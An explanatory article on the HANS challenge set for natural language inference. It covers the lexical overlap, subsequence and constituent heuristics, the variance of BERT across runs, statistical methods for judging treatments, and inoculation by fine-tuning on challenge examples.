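# Inoculation by fine-tuning and syntactic augmentation against the HANS heuristics

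## The inference task, the three heuristics and the HANS test

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses among three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. Researchers value the task as a test of language understanding because it requires little beyond working out what the two sentences mean and comparing them. The program doesn't have to search a long document or compose text.

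By the late 2010s, neural networks did well on the standard NLI tests. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed that a crude shortcut could account for much of that success. The models they examined tended to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the premise. For example, they would judge that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors". To expose this shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which a model relying on word overlap must get wrong. Researchers call a test set with many cases where a suspected shortcut fails a challenge set.

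There are two common ways to address such a failure. Inoculation trains an already trained model a little further on a small number of challenge examples. Syntactic augmentation adds grammatically transformed sentences, for instance with subject and object swapped, to the training data before training starts. Either method can also help diagnose the failure. A model that improves after a few hundred examples may have lacked only those examples, while one that still fails may lack something that examples cannot easily supply.

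### From sentence pairs to a trained model

The models that fail on HANS learned the task from the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, or MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Its training portion holds 392,702 pairs. Three pairs from the corpus, one per label, give the flavour:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
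|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction |

The labels are based on ordinary judgement, not formal logic. One of the four people who checked the vegetarian pair thought it was an entailment.

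To build MNLI, Williams and colleagues took premises from existing text, such as government reports, fiction, travel guides and telephone transcripts, and showed each one to a paid crowdworker. The worker then wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect.

The strongest model in the 2019 study was BERT, a network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google described in *BERT* (2018). Its training has two stages. The first, pretraining, uses unlabelled text consisting of 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the word pieces, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict each selected piece from the words on both sides. It also trains the network to predict whether a second passage followed the first in the original text or was chosen at random.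 Together, these tasks store a good deal of information about English in the network's 110 million adjustable weights.

Fine-tuning, the second stage, turns this general-purpose network into an NLI model. The network receives the premise and hypothesis as a single string with a separator between them. It produces a list of 768 numbers for a marker at the front of the string, and one new layer converts that list into a score for each label. With three labels, the new layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Training on MNLI adjusts these and all the older weights together, and takes one to a few hours depending on the hardware. A fine-tuned BERT therefore gets most of its knowledge of grammar from the first stage and learns what counts as entailment only in the second, from MNLI.

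### Three heuristics, one inside the next

In this literature, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that is not a valid inference but gives the right label often enough that a model still uses it after training. McCoy and colleagues defined three such heuristics.

| Heuristic | Assumption | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge. | The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor paid the judge. |
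| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails every complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

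The two lexical overlap pairs have the same hypothesis, and their premises contain the same words in a different order, which determines the answer. In the constituent pairs, the answer depends on a word outside the hypothesis. "Before" implies that the actor slept, but "if" does not.

The three heuristics are nested. A parse tree is a diagram of how the words of a sentence group into phrases. Any complete phrase in the tree is also an unbroken run of words, and any unbroken run consists of the premise's own words. So the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. "The actor slept", which follows "if" in its premise, falls under all three. "The lawyer danced" falls under subsequence and lexical overlap, because its words are adjacent in the premise but don't form a clause there. "The lawyer" belongs with "near", and the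 senator is the one who dances. "The actor paid the judge" falls under lexical overlap alone.

A wrong answer on a constituent pair therefore does not show which rule a model follows. A model that ignores word order will make that mistake, and so will one that uses word order and phrase structure but treats every clause in the premise as entailed.

### The construction of HANS

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates instead of collecting sentences. A template is a sentence pattern with slots, for example:

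The N₁ P the N₂ V. ↛ The N₂ V.

Here N stands for a noun, P for a preposition, V for a verb, and the struck arrow for "does not entail". For example, filling the slots can give "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". Each heuristic has ten templates, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template supplied 1,000 pairs, which makes 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. The thirty templates are the subcases of HANS, and every pair within a subcase has the same correct label.

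The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, so HANS separates their examples into three groups. No hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken run of words from its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence group is a complete phrase of its premise. Each group therefore tests its heuristic on cases that the narrower heuristics do not cover.

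Templates also let the builders control two ways in which the test could have misled, one of which was through implausible sentences. A model could reject a swapped sentence such as "The book read the student" as absurd without comparing it to the premise. The builders therefore chose core nouns, such as "doctor", "lawyer", "actor" and "senator", that make sensible subjects for every verb and sensible objects for every transitive verb, such as "call", "help" and "visit". Where a template needed other words, they chose those by hand with the same aim.

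The other control restricts HANS to verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant patterns, so that a model has had a chance to learn them. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but recognizing this requires knowing that "believed" can introduce a whole clause. A model that had seen "believed" only in sentences like "I believed the man" could not fairly be expected to know that.

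HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, where MNLI has three, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart on these sentences. Given "The actor was helped by the judge", the actor may also have helped the judge, which would make the label neutral. But a listener would normally take the sentence to suggest that the actor didn't, which would make the label contradiction under the loose definition that MNLI annotators used. To score a three-label model on HANS, the researchers took its highest-scoring label and counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. Adding the contradiction and neutral scores together first made little difference, and neither did merging the two labels before training.

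McCoy and colleagues gauged the difficulty of HANS by giving a sample of it to people. Three annotators with a background in linguistics averaged 97%. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, even after the researchers discarded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. An earlier study had found 92% for the same population on MNLI, so HANS is harder than MNLI for untrained readers, at least at the speed at which crowdworkers read. The workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so a bias towards answering "entailment" does not explain their errors.

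### Why MNLI favours the heuristics

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training set, so it does little to change a rule that rarely causes errors there. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs to which each heuristic applies and sorted them by whether the label agreed with the heuristic.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
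| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

Because the heuristics are nested, the 261 pairs include the 72, and the 72 include the 58. Subtracting 58 from 72 leaves only 14 pairs, in a corpus of almost 393,000, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise but is neither a complete phrase in it nor entailed by it. The non-entailed half of the subsequence group in HANS consists of such pairs.

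In 133 of the 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle all of these by learning a separate rule, that a missing "not" means contradiction, while still relying on word overlap elsewhere. Only the other 128 pairs provide some evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" paired with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

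Pairs with complete overlap, supporting and contradicting combined, make up about 0.6% of the training set, which is not much evidence for any rule. The table omits the far more numerous pairs whose sentences share only some of their words, and a model presumably learns from those too.

The imbalance probably comes from the crowdworkers. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), Min, McCoy and colleagues suggest that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed a sentence that had to be true. They could do this quickly by dropping an adjective or a trailing phrase. Few people, asked for a false sentence, would think of swapping the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues also claim that any corpus made this way would have the same slant. Both ideas are plausible given the prompt, but they remain conjectures because nobody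 observed the workers.

A model's design could also make it more likely to adopt a particular heuristic. A network that receives its input as an unordered collection of words can use only the words' identities, which suits the lexical overlap heuristic. One that processes its input word by word might adopt the subsequence heuristic, and one that builds its representation of a sentence from its phrases might adopt the constituent heuristic. McCoy and colleagues chose three of their four models to represent these designs.

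### The results of 2019

The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and has no access to their order. ESIM is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time. SPINN combines words into phrases along a parse tree supplied with the input. These three models and BERT were trained on MNLI. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the MNLI test set and on the non-entailed half of HANS.

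| Model | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap, non-entailed | Subsequence, non-entailed | Constituent, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (bag of words) | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (recurrent) | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (tree-based) | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Always giving the most common label on MNLI would score about 36%, so all four models had learned a good deal. They scored between 93% and 100% on the entailed half of HANS, but nine of their twelve scores on the non-entailed half were below 10%. Guessing would have given about 50%. In those nine cases, the models labelled more than 90% of the non-entailed pairs as entailed, as a model following the heuristics would.

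The link between a model's design and the heuristic it adopts was weaker than expected, since every model failed on all three groups. Difficulty did not follow the nesting of the heuristics either. BERT did worse on subsequence pairs than on constituent pairs, though the constituent heuristic is the narrower rule. Either the subsequence constructions in HANS are harder, or BERT follows a broad rule with some exceptions.

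BERT's scores vary between training runs, but the pattern has held up. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT with ordinary training averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the same three groups. BERT is now dated, though, and the other three models are older still. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), Min, Yang and Wein found that the much larger GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS overall without any worked examples. BERT is still convenient for studying why a model fails, because anyone can retrain it in a few hours on data they choose and see what changes.

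### Data gap and model limit

Results like these have two possible explanations. The model's training data may have lacked examples that show the required distinction (a data gap), or the model may be unable to represent or learn that distinction (a model limit). *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) calls these "dataset weakness" and "model weakness", and points out that a single failure can involve both.

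DA's design certainly limits it on some pairs. Because it ignores word order and "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" contain the same words, it must give both premises the same answer when the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". One of those answers is wrong, and no amount of training data can change that.

BERT's failure is harder to explain, because BERT does receive word order. McCoy and colleagues lean towards a gap in the training data as the cause. They cite earlier work by Yoav Goldberg in which the same pretrained BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object at least some of the time. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 0% on HANS pairs in which the two sentences differ only by swapping subject and object. Fine-tuning on such a small corpus is unlikely to have erased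 what BERT learned in pretraining. More likely, BERT still had the information, but nothing in MNLI tied it to entailment. This inference is reasonable but not proven, because a network can encode enough grammar to choose between "is" and "are" without encoding, in usable form, everything it needs to work out who did what to whom in a passive sentence.

SPINN was trained on the same pairs as DA and ESIM but did somewhat better on the subsequence and constituent groups, so MNLI must contain some signal against the heuristics that a suitable design can exploit. The advantage is small, however, and part of it may arise because SPINN is less inclined to answer "entailment" in general, since it was also the weakest of the four models on entailed constituent pairs, at 93%.

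Min, McCoy and colleagues apply the two explanations to BERT. Their Missed Connection Hypothesis, which corresponds to the data gap, is that BERT extracts the relevant syntax but does not use it, because few MNLI examples indicate how syntax affects inference. Their Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, a form of model limit, is that pretraining never gave BERT some of the syntactic information it needs. This limit is milder than DA's because enough further training might supply the missing information. Both hypotheses can be true at once if BERT has learned some parts of English syntax and not others.

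The hypotheses predict different effects from adding training examples. If BERT already represents the relevant syntax and has only failed to connect it to the inference task, a few examples of one construction should be enough to make it use that syntax, and its accuracy should rise on other constructions too. If its representations are inadequate, it will have to learn each construction separately, from many more examples, and training on one should do little for the others.

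## Measuring how badly a model fails before treating it

Both hypotheses concern how a model's accuracy changes when it trains on new examples, so testing them starts with measuring the untreated model's accuracy. This takes more than one training run, because the same procedure can produce models that behave very differently on HANS.

### From training to thirty scores

Researchers first fine-tune BERT on MNLI, then check its accuracy on MNLI pairs it did not train on. The MNLI test labels are not public, so they usually use the development set, which has 9,815 pairs. A score near 84% confirms that training worked. If the score were much lower, a poor HANS result would be weak evidence that the model relies on the heuristics.

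The model then labels HANS, and the researcher merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into non-entailment, as in the original study. The researcher also needs to split the scores by label, because an overall score hides the failure. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times. Mean accuracy on entailed pairs was 96% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequence and 99% for constituent. On non-entailed pairs it was 28%, 5% and 13% respectively. The average of all six is 57%, slightly better than guessing, although these models answered "entailment" to almost everything.

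The scores also need to be split by subcase. The 28% is an average over five constructions, with scores ranging from 1% on passives to 45% on conjunctions. A treatment that only improved subject-object swap, from its mean of 19% to 100%, would raise that average by 16 points, which might look like a general improvement.

### Why one run misleads

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same MNLI sentence pairs. They differed only in the random starting weights of the new layer and the order of the training pairs. On the MNLI development set, the models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of sentence pairs on average. But on subject-object swap, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

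The table gives percentage accuracy on the five non-entailed lexical overlap subcases. The first column of figures comes from the single BERT run in the original HANS paper.

| Subcase | Original single run | Lowest of 100 | Mean of 100 | Highest of 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 18 | 9 | 33 | 67 | 14 |
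| Conjunction | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The original run scored below the mean on all five. Its 0% on subject-object swap, which was part of the argument that MNLI had left BERT's knowledge of grammar unused, was partly bad luck. The argument still holds, and the best runs arguably strengthen it. All 100 models scored at least 93% on entailed lexical overlap pairs, so the model that rejected 66% of the swapped sentences was not just rejecting everything. It had picked up some sensitivity to subjects and objects from the same data that left other runs with none. No run got more than 4% of the passives right, however. That could be due to a deeper gap in the data or a limit of the model, and the baseline results alone are not enough to tell which.

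The 100-run study by McCoy and colleagues offers a likely reason for the spread. Many settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, and small chance differences in training determine which one a run ends up in. If so, MNLI accuracy helps little in choosing among models.

A larger test set would not help much either. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT ten times and split the variance of its accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model gets pair i right and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the number of pairs. Then

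Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The variation in a model's score between runs has two parts. The first comes from predictions on individual sentence pairs changing independently, and it shrinks as the test grows. The second comes from pairs that go right or wrong together, as those from the same template tend to, and it may not shrink at all. On HANS as a whole, the standard deviation was 1.51 percentage points, while the first part alone would have produced only 0.10. On MNLI, the total was 0.24 points. Adding thousands of pairs from the same HANS templates would leave the uncertainty almost unchanged, so reducing it requires more runs.

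Zhou and colleagues also tried using 80% of HANS to choose when to stop training and the rest for testing. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only slightly, from 1.57 to 1.51.

Pretraining also adds variation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times with different starting weights and a different order of text, then fine-tuned each result on MNLI five times. Two models that shared a pretraining run agreed on 88% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, and two from different pretraining runs agreed on 82%. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining runs. A treatment that works on the standard BERT download may therefore work partly because of that particular set of weights. Few researchers can repeat the check from scratch, since each pretraining run took four and a half days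 on 16 of Google's specialised chips, but the team published all 25 models.

Sellam and colleagues also provide a statistical test that accounts for the choice of both pretraining runs and test examples. It repeatedly resamples both with replacement and counts how often the apparent benefit disappears. Ignoring the variation in either can make a result look more reliable than it is. In their comparison of two treatments for gender bias, resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, while resampling both gave 0.132.

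### How many runs a given gain requires

Suppose a researcher plans to train n untreated models and n treated ones and compare their mean accuracies. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, assumed equal in both groups, and Δ the smallest gain worth detecting. The usual targets are a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size Δ. The standard approximation is then

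n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

For subject-object swap, σ is 17 points. Detecting a gain of 10 points requires n = 15.7 × 1.7² ≈ 45.4, which rounds up to 46 runs per group. The next table gives n for other gains and for the average over all non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, where σ is 12 points.

| Gain to detect | Runs per group, subject-object swap | Runs per group, non-entailed lexical overlap |
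|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 182 | 91 |
| 10 points | 46 | 23 |
| 20 points | 12 | 6 |
| 30 points | 6 | 3 |

With one run per group, the difference between two untreated models on subject-object swap has a standard deviation of 17 × √2 ≈ 24 points. A gain of that size in a single before-and-after comparison of separately trained models would therefore not be unusual even if the treatment had no effect.

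Reusing a published baseline saves a good deal of computing. The weights of the 100 untreated models are public, and with those models as the comparison group, detecting a 10-point gain on subject-object swap takes about 30 treated runs. Min and colleagues used this baseline and gave most of their augmentation strategies five runs each. By the same formula, five runs are enough to reliably detect a gain of about 15 points on non-entailed lexical overlap, so they could easily have missed a smaller gain.

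Inoculation can also be tested with fewer models, because it starts from a trained model and the researcher can test that same model before and after. The number of models needed is about 7.8 × (s/Δ)², where s is the standard deviation of the change and Δ is the average change to be detected. If a trial showed that s was 10 points, eight models would be enough to detect an average gain of 10 points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a trial of about ten runs to estimate s.

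These figures are minimums. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, which accuracies that pile up near 0% are not, and it gives too low a number when n is very small. The estimate of σ may also be too low. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes a case in which a five-run trial underestimated the standard deviation by 40%, leading the experimenter to plan 7 runs when 17 were necessary. The paper advises at least 20 trial runs and more final runs than the calculation prescribes. It also recommends Welch's t-test, which suits this problem because it does not require equal spread in the two groups, and a treatment that works every time will shrink the spread. Even a sound test can give a false positive with five runs per group. When Colas and colleagues compared five runs of a learning algorithm with five more runs of the same algorithm, they got a "significant"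 difference (p = 0.031).

Newer systems' scores can also vary, even without retraining. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. All of that variation came from using a fixed model repeatedly.

### The human baseline

A low score counts against a model only if the test is fair, and the human results suggest that HANS mostly is. The three experts' accuracy was 97%, so nearly all the labels must match how a careful reader understands the sentences. But each expert saw only one example from each of 114 fine-grained categories, which is enough to check the labels and too few to set a precise ceiling on accuracy.

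The crowdworkers' 76% accuracy may partly reflect haste. McCoy and colleagues report that those who passed the control questions spent 8.9 seconds per example, while those who failed spent 4.2. Some constructions also mislead people in ordinary reading. In an earlier experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin.

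Crowdworkers averaged 76%, so it would be unfair to fault a model just for scoring below 100%. BERT's overall mean of 57% is 19 points lower, a moderate gap. The pattern of errors differs far more. Crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels, while BERT averaged about 98% on entailed pairs and 15% on non-entailed ones. Difficult sentences can explain the crowdworkers' evenly spread errors, but not why BERT's fall almost entirely on non-entailed pairs.

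### Telling better judgement from more frequent "no"

Judging a treatment requires measuring accuracy on both entailed and non-entailed pairs. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs shows whether a model relies on the heuristics, but a model can raise it simply by answering "non-entailment" more often, which lowers its accuracy on entailed pairs. BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs did fall when Min and colleagues raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

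Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on entailed pairs and accuracy on non-entailed pairs. A hypothetical model that answers "entailment" to 95 of 100 entailed pairs and 90 of 100 non-entailed pairs is right on 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, so its balanced accuracy is 52.5%. A model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. On the whole of HANS, which has equal numbers of each label, balanced accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. On a test with 90 entailed pairs and 10 non-entailed ones, always answering "entailment" gives an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

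The other measure, d' ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that each pair produces some amount of evidence for entailment, that this evidence follows a bell curve for each label, and that the two curves have the same width. The model answers "entailment" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Then

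d' = z(rate of "entailment" on entailed pairs) − z(rate of "entailment" on non-entailed pairs),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. The result is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d' where it was.

For the hypothetical model, d' = z(95%) − z(90%) = 1.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The table compares this model with two treated versions, which are also hypothetical.

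| Model | "Entailment" on entailed pairs | "Entailment" on non-entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs | Balanced accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 95% | 90% | 10% | 52.5% | 0.36 |
| Treatment A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 0.25 |
| Treatment B | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 |

Both treatments raise accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 10% to 50%. Treatment A mostly makes the model answer "no" more often, and d' falls slightly even though balanced accuracy rises. Treatment B makes the model better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs.

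The same calculation on real figures gives a d' on HANS of about 1.4 for crowdworkers and 1.0 for BERT, a smaller gap than BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs suggests. If the bell-curve assumptions held, moving BERT's threshold to the midpoint would bring it to about 69% on both labels, a gain of more than 50 points on non-entailed pairs, without its learning any new syntax. But the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS use different constructions, so some of BERT's d' may reflect a bias toward certain sentence patterns.

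Comparing similar constructions reduces this problem. Balanced accuracy and d' both need an entailed subcase and a non-entailed one, because each subcase has only one correct label. BERT averaged 83% on entailed conjunctions and 45% on non-entailed ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 64% and a d' of about 0.8. On passives it averaged almost 100% and 1%, a balanced accuracy of about 50%, so it hardly distinguished entailed passives from non-entailed ones.

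For the passives, d' is close to useless because z approaches ±infinity as a rate approaches 0% or 100%, so a few answers near those extremes can change d' a lot. Going from 990 to 999 "entailment" answers out of 1,000 adds 0.76 to d', while going from 500 to 509 adds 0.02. BERT's d' of 1.0 on the whole of HANS is similarly sensitive, and would be about 1.3 if its rate on entailed pairs were 99% instead of 98%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count of "entailment" answers and 1 to the total, which keeps z finite but makes it depend on the size of the test. A rate of 100% then gives a z of 3.29 on 1,000 pairs and 2.58 on 100.

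## Fine-tuning a trained model on a few challenge examples

After measuring a baseline, a researcher can find out how much extra training it takes to repair the failure. Liu and colleagues introduced inoculation for this purpose in 2019. The researcher fine-tunes the model on a small amount of challenge data to see whether it can adapt. The name comes from medicine, with the model as the patient and the challenge set as the pathogen. Inoculation prompting, described in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), is a different technique in which the fine-tuning data includes an instruction to show an unwanted trait. This makes the model less likely to show that trait when the instruction is absent.

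### The procedure

The method starts from a model that has already learned the task from the original data and does clearly worse on the challenge set.

1. Split the challenge set into a training part and a test part.
2. Draw 1,000 examples at random from the training part, then take smaller samples from within them. If one sample has 5 examples and the next has 100, the 5 are among the 100, and the 100 are among the 1,000.
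3. For each sample size, go back to the original model and continue training it on those challenge examples alone.
4. After each pass through the examples, measure accuracy on the original development set. Halve the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, whenever that accuracy fails to improve. Stop after five passes without improvement.
5. Test the resulting model on both the original test set and the test part of the challenge set.

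Because the samples are nested, each larger sample only adds examples to the smaller one before it, which makes the effect of sample size easier to see. But all the results then depend on one random draw, so the whole procedure is worth repeating with several draws.

Liu and colleagues call the untreated model's shortfall on the challenge set the performance gap. Let O be its accuracy on the original test set, C₀ its accuracy on the challenge set, and C₁ its challenge accuracy after inoculation. Then

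share of the gap closed = (C₁ − C₀) / (O − C₀).

A hypothetical model with O = 77%, C₀ = 57% and C₁ = 75.5% has closed 18.5 points of a 20-point gap, or 92.5%.

### Three outcomes

Liu and colleagues describe three clear results and give a reading of each.

| Outcome | Challenge accuracy | Original accuracy | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery (Outcome 1) | Rises to the original score or close to it | Stays high | The original data lacked variety (a data gap) |
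| No change (Outcome 2) | Stays low | Stays high | The model cannot adapt even after some exposure (a model limit) |
| Trade-off (Outcome 3) | May or may not rise | Falls | The challenge examples conflict with the original data in some way |

A trade-off is the hardest outcome to interpret. The two datasets might have different proportions of each label, or one might contain a giveaway pattern that the other lacks. A model that learns the challenge data's pattern then does worse on the original data, whether or not it could have learned the underlying skill. Results can also fall between these categories, for example when a model closes half the gap and loses two points on the original test.

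### Results on four stress tests

The method was first tried on tests from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018). They had taken 100 MNLI pairs that a leading model got wrong and sorted them by likely cause. Word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors, negation words for 13%, and premises much longer than their hypotheses for 3%. Bad grammar or spelling accounted for another 3%. Naik and colleagues then automatically edited the MNLI development set to produce thousands of such cases.

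The table gives the accuracy of the six tested models, which scored 64–74% on the unedited pairs. It also shows what happened when Liu and colleagues inoculated two other models, ESIM and DA.

| Test | Edit to each MNLI pair | Accuracy of the six models | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47–58% | Recovery |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 40–52% | Recovery |
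| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | 48–64% | No change |
| Spelling | Misspell a word in the hypothesis | 51–68% | No change |

The first three edits add a statement that is always true, which cannot change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, so each pair keeps its MNLI label. Despite the odd wording, people's labels matched the correct ones on 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length mismatch pairs, close to the usual agreement on MNLI.

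On the word overlap and negation tests, 100 fine-tuning examples were enough for ESIM to close over 90% of the performance gap while keeping its accuracy on MNLI. That is less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training set. Liu and colleagues conclude that these two tests exploit a weakness in the data that is easy to fix.

On spelling and length mismatch, neither model closed much of the gap, though neither lost accuracy on MNLI. A version of ESIM that also processed each word letter by letter did no better on spelling, so the problem goes beyond how the model represents individual words. The length mismatch result is weaker evidence of a model limit, because ESIM started only 2.5% below its MNLI accuracy, and a chance gain of one point would close 40% of that gap. Two other tests, on numerical reasoning and reading comprehension, produced trade-offs.

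The "word overlap" stress test differs from HANS, though the two are easy to confuse. HANS hypotheses use only words from the premise, whereas the stress test adds the same four words to every hypothesis. The premise usually lacks these words, so adding them tends to reduce the overlap. A model can pass by learning to ignore them, without using grammar. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020) accordingly treats the two as separate tests of models trained on MNLI. ESIM's recovery on the stress test after 100 examples therefore gives little reason to expect it to recover as quickly on HANS.

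### Inoculation on HANS itself

In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) inoculated a model against HANS to produce several models that did about equally well on MNLI but differed on HANS. They wanted to see whether ten labelled examples would be enough to rank these models. They started with RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, already trained on MNLI, and trained it further on small batches of HANS pairs, with one update to the weights after each batch.

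| Updates on HANS | Subsequence accuracy (%) | Constituent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 57.8 |
| 25 | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| 50 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| 75 | 87.1 | 70.1 |
| 100 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| 150 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

Since HANS has equal numbers of each label, a model cannot score above 99% just by predicting "no" more often. With small batches, 150 updates probably use no more than a few thousand pairs.

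In Liu and colleagues' terms, this looks like a recovery, since Singhal and colleagues describe the models as performing similarly on MNLI. But each row comes from a single model, and the sharp rise on constituent pairs between 75 and 100 updates might come earlier or later in another run. The training and test pairs also share the HANS constructions, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a construction it had not trained on. McCoy and colleagues had earlier used augmentation rather than inoculation, mixing HANS-like pairs into the MNLI training data from the start.

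### Lossless inoculation

Liu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and, for each sample size, reported the one that gave the best challenge accuracy. Because this rule doesn't consider accuracy on the original task, it may select a model that has forgotten much of that task. The choice of learning rate could then produce a trade-off where a lower rate would have produced a recovery.

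Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, changed the rule. For each number of challenge examples k, they trained J versions of the model, M₁ to M_J, with different learning rates, numbers of passes and, for BERT, random seeds. They then kept the version with the best average score:

M* = argmax over M in {M₁, …, M_J} of ½ [S_challenge(M) + S_original(M)].

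Here S_challenge(M) and S_original(M) are the model's accuracies on the new and old tasks, and "argmax" means the version for which the expression is largest. Suppose one learning rate gives 98% on the challenge set and 70% on MNLI, and another gives 94% and 83%. Liu and colleagues' rule picks the first. The new rule picks the second because its average is 88.5%, compared with 84% for the first.

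Richardson and colleagues call this lossless inoculation, though the rule only discourages losses. It would allow a five-point loss on MNLI if the challenge score rose by six points. They mention a stricter alternative, choosing the version with the highest challenge score among those whose original score has not fallen much.

Their challenge sets, which they call semantic fragments, test eight narrow skills. Six concern elementary logic, such as counting, conditionals and comparisons of height. The other two concern monotonicity, the rules for when replacing a word with a broader or narrower one preserves truth. For example, "All dogs danced" entails "All poodles danced" but not "All mammals danced". A program generated the sentences, and the logic tests used names of people and places that did not appear in training. They varied k from 50 to 3,000.

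Before inoculation, BERT averaged 47% on the logic fragments and 63% on the monotonicity fragments. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 34%. The table shows percentage accuracy after inoculation.

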